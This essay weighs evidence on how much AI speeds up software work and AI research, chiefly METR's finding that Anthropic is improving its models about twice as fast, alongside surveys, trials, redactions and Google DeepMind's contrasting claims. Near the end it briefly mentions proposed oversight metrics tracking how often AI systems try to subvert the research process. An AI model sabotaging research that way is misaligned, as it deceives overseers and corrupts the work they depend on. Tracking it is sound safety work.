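Suppose AI makes a group of developers twice as fast, and three surveys of them give 2.8x, 3x and 3.2x. The average is 3x, and more surveys wouldn't bring it closer to 2x, because an error they all share doesn't average out.

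Now suppose a trial with the same developers gives 1.5x, which is too low because they held back the tasks where AI helps most. Averaging the trial with the surveys would give a good answer only by luck, since nobody knows how large either bias is. It is safer to conclude that the true figure lies between 1.5x and 2.8x. Bracketing an answer like this requires knowing only the direction of each bias. The most useful sources are then the highest of those that are too low and the lowest of those that are too high. (Chance makes this slightly risky, because the highest of several noisy estimates is often one that chance has pushed up.)

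METR (2026) combined evidence less numerically in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had cited a survey of its staff, which METR thought showed little because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". If the survey had been the only evidence, METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests had found the model incapable of automating research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. The tests and the lack of public reports could also mislead, but for different reasons than a staff survey.

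Bracketing fails if someone gets the direction of a bias wrong. METR's follow-up trial probably gave too low a figure because of who took part, but if developers also handed in worse work when using AI, that would push the figure up. Two sources can also share an error. METR's transcript study relied on a language model's guesses about how long work would take by hand, and survey respondents guessed the same thing. If people and models both overestimate this, the two estimates will agree but both be too high.

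The sources must also measure the same quantity. If a trial showed a speed uplift of at least 1.5x and a survey showed a value uplift of at most 1.4x, both could be right, because AI might save a lot of time on work that isn't worth much.

### Coding in early 2026

METR has produced all three kinds of estimate for software work around the same time.

| Evidence | People | Uplift | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
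| Trial from August 2025 | 47 new developers | 1.04x (0.92x to 1.18x) | Too low |
| Same trial | 10 returning developers | 1.22x (0.92x to 1.61x) | Too low |
| Transcripts, January 2026 | 7 METR staff | 1.5x to 13x, depending on the person | Too high |
| Survey, about March 2026 | 349 technical workers | 3x for speed (median) | Probably too high |
| Same survey | 349 technical workers | 1.4x to 2x for value (medians) | Probably too high |

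The main reason to think the trial's figures are too low is that more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*).

The transcript figures in the table are separate upper limits for seven people, so the table does not show that uplift lies somewhere between 1.04x and 13x. The 13x limit applies to one person and can't be used to estimate a typical developer's uplift. The lowest of the seven limits is 1.5x, which holds unless that person also got a lot of help from AI outside the recorded sessions.

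The figures in the table don't form a strict bracket, because that would need a lower and an upper limit for the same people. The trial covered open-source developers, the transcripts covered METR's technical staff, and the survey mixed academics, engineers and founders. These groups may benefit from AI by very different amounts.

The difference in dates matters less for the lower limit. Coding tools improved between late 2025 and March 2026, so if the trial's figure was too low for its own period, it was probably too low for March as well. The upper limits don't carry forward in the same way, because a limit from January 2026 could be well below what the same people gain from the agents available that December.

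Chance also makes the lower limit less certain. Pooling the trial's two groups, with more weight on the more precise result, gives an estimate of about 1.07x and an interval from 0.95x to 1.20x. The interval includes 1x, so AI may have made no difference on the tasks developers submitted.

If the groups are similar enough to compare, the combined evidence is consistent with a speed uplift of about 1x to 3x for a typical experienced developer in early 2026. The upper limit assumes that the METR survey overstates the median, which is likely but unproven. The same reasoning gives an uplift in value of about 1x to 2x.

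An uplift at either end of the range, 1x or 3x, seems unlikely. An uplift of 1x would mean that the developers who refused to work without AI were wrong about its effect, along with nearly everyone METR surveyed. An uplift of 3x would require the tasks missing from the trial to make up most of developers' work, even if AI made those tasks ten times faster. At the software firm that ordered its engineers to double their output, AI raised merged pull requests to between about 1.5 and 2.09 times the old level by April 2026. This count provides a separate check, with different weaknesses from a survey or a trial, and it falls in the middle of the range.

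### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI research is harder to study than open-source coding because much of it happens inside companies that publish little about how they work. In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine its records. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work, which took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training computation, staffing and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

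According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions. However, Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it had to rely on Anthropic's test results for them.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025.

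| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9x (1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Other reasonable choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4x |

The interval in the first row covers only uncertainty about each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. That assumption matters because the hardest tasks set the scale for the newest models. If the index places those tasks too far apart, recent progress looks faster than it was. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the scores alone can't distinguish a slight acceleration from a near tripling.

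The choice of baseline also matters. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later acceleration look larger. For example, if scores had been rising by 10 points a year and then rose by 19 a year, the acceleration would be 1.9x. If Anthropic's normal pace was 13 points a year, the acceleration would be about 1.5x.

METR offers two explanations for the 1.4x figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of its later growth was just catching up. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than it does, which would make their scores a poor standard for judging Anthropic's progress.

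A single big improvement can also look like a lasting change of pace. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump in scores with Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, suggested that the company might have used an unusually large amount of computation, in which case progress could slow again once computation returned to its usual trend. The analysis also suggested that Anthropic might tune its models to its internal benchmarks, the reverse of METR's second explanation.

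METR's access helped with the first of these doubts. METR saw data on training computation and confidently ruled out faster growth in computation as the cause of the acceleration. It also saw scores for models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped at Mythos and then continued at the old rate. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x.

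The index may miss some progress that matters for research. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes an internal model that scored only 1.5 points above its predecessor on the AECI, equivalent to about a month of progress. But the model scored much higher than Mythos Preview's 54.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic hadn't given the model a full range of general skills because it was meant only for internal use.

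Taking all the evidence together, most of METR's team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI would be multiplying progress by 2/1.2, or about 1.7x. The same calculation gives about 1.2x if the overall acceleration is 1.3x, and 2.1x if it is 3x.

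The 80% is a subjective judgement, and the interviews show why it is hard to make. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed, and METR believes other factors played a large role in late 2025.

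Even complete records on staffing and computation would not fully show how much the AI tools contributed. Anthropic hired people, bought computing power and improved its AI tools over the same months, and there is no comparable company that hired and bought computing power in the same way without improving its AI tools.

### Twelve times faster and twice as fast

Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure for their own work. In informal Slack polls, they voted with emoji on how much faster the most capable internal model made them. The average in October was about 12x, according to Brinsa.

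METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, with good reason. The people who care most about AI tools may be the most likely to vote, and on Slack they can see earlier votes before adding their own. A few extreme answers can also skew the average. For example, nine votes for 5x and one for 75x would average 12x.

But even if 12x were exactly right, it wouldn't contradict METR's 2x, because the polls asked about people's own work, while METR estimated how fast the company's models improve. Faster researchers still have to wait for computing power, and ten quick experiments may produce nothing useful.

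To show how much these limits could matter, the table applies the formula from Redwood Research to different shares of researchers' pre-AI working time. It assumes that AI makes the work in that share 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged.

| Share of old work that is 12x faster | Researcher uplift | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 12x | 2.9x |
| 90% | 5.7x | 2.1x |
| Half | 1.8x | 1.3x |

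A true answer of 12x is therefore compatible with almost any figure in METR's range of 1.3x to 3x, so the polls are little help in choosing one.

The claim in the first row is also very strong. Redwood Research's test for an uplift of a given size across all work is whether a company would be just as happy to give up AI if its employees could do everything, including meetings and thinking, faster by that factor. Redwood considered even a 4x uplift of this kind very unlikely when Anthropic's staff reported that figure for Mythos.

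The two numbers also have different baselines. Staff were presumably comparing their work with what they would do without AI, whereas METR compared Anthropic's progress with a period when its researchers already used Claude. If AI had already made progress 1.2 times as fast in that earlier period, a further doubling would bring it to 2.4 times the pace without AI.

Cotra reasons in the opposite direction, from doubled progress to a researcher uplift of perhaps 10x, and observes that this fits the polls surprisingly well. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Cotra calls the 10x very uncertain and different assumptions about computing power would change it a lot. Kwa (2026) used the amount of code Anthropic's engineers merged to estimate an uplift of about 2.5x for the second quarter of 2026. That doesn't refute the higher figures, since Kwa considered only the benefit from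 coding agents and Anthropic's models have since improved, but estimates of researcher uplift still differ widely.

### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it wanted to protect confidential details that could help competitors move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Cotra notes that the redactions include METR's reasons for thinking AI is the main cause of the continuing acceleration. Mowshowitz says they also cover METR's analysis of bottlenecks, although Lorica reports its conclusion that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

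Because this evidence was removed from the public version, other people can't check whether METR's team weighed it well. The removal doesn't bias the team's own judgement, since they saw the evidence. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged this problem but said the details were commercially sensitive. Even full publication might not settle that question, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

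Anthropic's power to refuse requests could have affected what METR saw, but it's hard to say whether that would push the result up or down. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might like to hear about rapid progress. But during the same weeks its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and a high figure could bring unwelcome attention from regulators. Because the direction of this bias is unknown, it gives no reason to treat the result as either an upper or a lower bound.

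Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a speedup of 1.97x. The two groups were looking at much of the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

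The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2x, and a measurement that could be anywhere from 1.3x to 3x can't show whether the company has crossed it. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress, plausibly caused by AI, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Cotra thinks this has already happened. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

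### Google DeepMind and the critics

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research at Google DeepMind. It says that some parts are becoming automated while people remain involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

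The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic in an interview published a few weeks later, on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) also links recursive self-improvement to the lab's faster launch schedule.

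These statements could all be true. AI could be doing a large share of the work while progress continues at its old rate, if each improvement has become harder to find. A company can also release models more often by splitting the same progress into smaller steps, without capabilities growing faster. The situation may also have changed after October. An interview about a company's products is weaker evidence than a safety report, but Google wrote both the report and the index behind it, and no outside group seems to have examined them as METR examined Anthropic's records.

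The contrast with Anthropic may be real. Anthropic may have better models for research, or its staff may use them more. But the companies measured progress with different indexes, and METR's estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the analysis. At 1.1x, most people would say Anthropic had no significant acceleration either.

Naam thinks benchmarks misrepresent what AI does in actual research. By his reconstruction, the best models in September had an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours on METR-style tasks. He estimates that this is 133 times the horizon for OpenAI's internal work and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends predict. He calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible because it hasn't published comparable data.

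This is good evidence that AI was not reliably doing long research projects alone at OpenAI or Google. It is much weaker evidence against a doubling of progress at Anthropic, because a researcher can save a lot of time by giving AI hundreds of ten-minute jobs. The internal figures may also understate capability. Naam discusses the objection that staff sometimes give models impossible tasks, which would lower the success rate without showing any weakness in the model.

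Other observers found METR's result unsurprising or even late. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x about six weeks earlier, in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, however, had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

### The missing evidence

The public evidence about Anthropic consists mainly of benchmark scores, interviews and polls. It includes no randomised trial, so it doesn't directly measure what the same researchers would have achieved without AI. A trial that withheld AI would be difficult to run, since METR struggled to find open-source developers willing to work without it, and Anthropic would lose valuable research time. It would be more practical to randomly give some teams an older model, as in METR's pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6. This would measure the gain from one model to the next, which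 determines whether progress keeps accelerating.

Evidence about open-ended research is also scarce. The AECI covers well-specified tasks, and Chan and colleagues note that current benchmarks focus mainly on software engineering rather than skills such as coming up with research ideas and deciding which to pursue. If AI makes experiments easier to run but doesn't help people choose them, a benchmark index could keep rising quickly while research speeds up much less.

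Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking how far companies have automated AI research and what follows from it. Several would help with the gaps in METR's assessment:

| Metric | What it could add |
|---|---|
| How researchers divide their time | The share of work to which a figure like 12x applies |
| Number of researchers | How much of the acceleration came from hiring |
| How the company divides its computing power | Whether experiments got more computation |
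| Share of research spending that goes to capital | Whether computing power is replacing staff |
| Trials comparing people and AI | Performance on the same research tasks |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI affects the direction of research as well as its execution |

Time records would probably be the most useful addition to the staff polls. If researchers recorded how long they spent coding, thinking and waiting for experiments, METR could at least reject poll answers that don't fit with how they spent the rest of the working week. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside groups build the time-tracking software. The records would have to start before the next big improvement in models, because nobody can accurately remember how they spent their working week a year ago.

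They also want companies to compare progress in automating safety research and capabilities research. A single speedup figure such as 2x can't show whether AI speeds up both. If safety research is harder to measure and therefore harder to automate, faster progress overall could leave it further behind. Other metrics cover oversight, including how often AI systems try to subvert the research process and whether people catch the errors they introduce.

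Much of this information is commercially sensitive, which is the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that companies report some metrics confidentially to governments, which could publish totals for the whole industry. This would let the public see whether research was accelerating overall without revealing which company had found a better method. But totals couldn't show whether Anthropic and Google DeepMind are really progressing at different rates. An auditor with access to both companies could check this by applying the same index and baseline to each.
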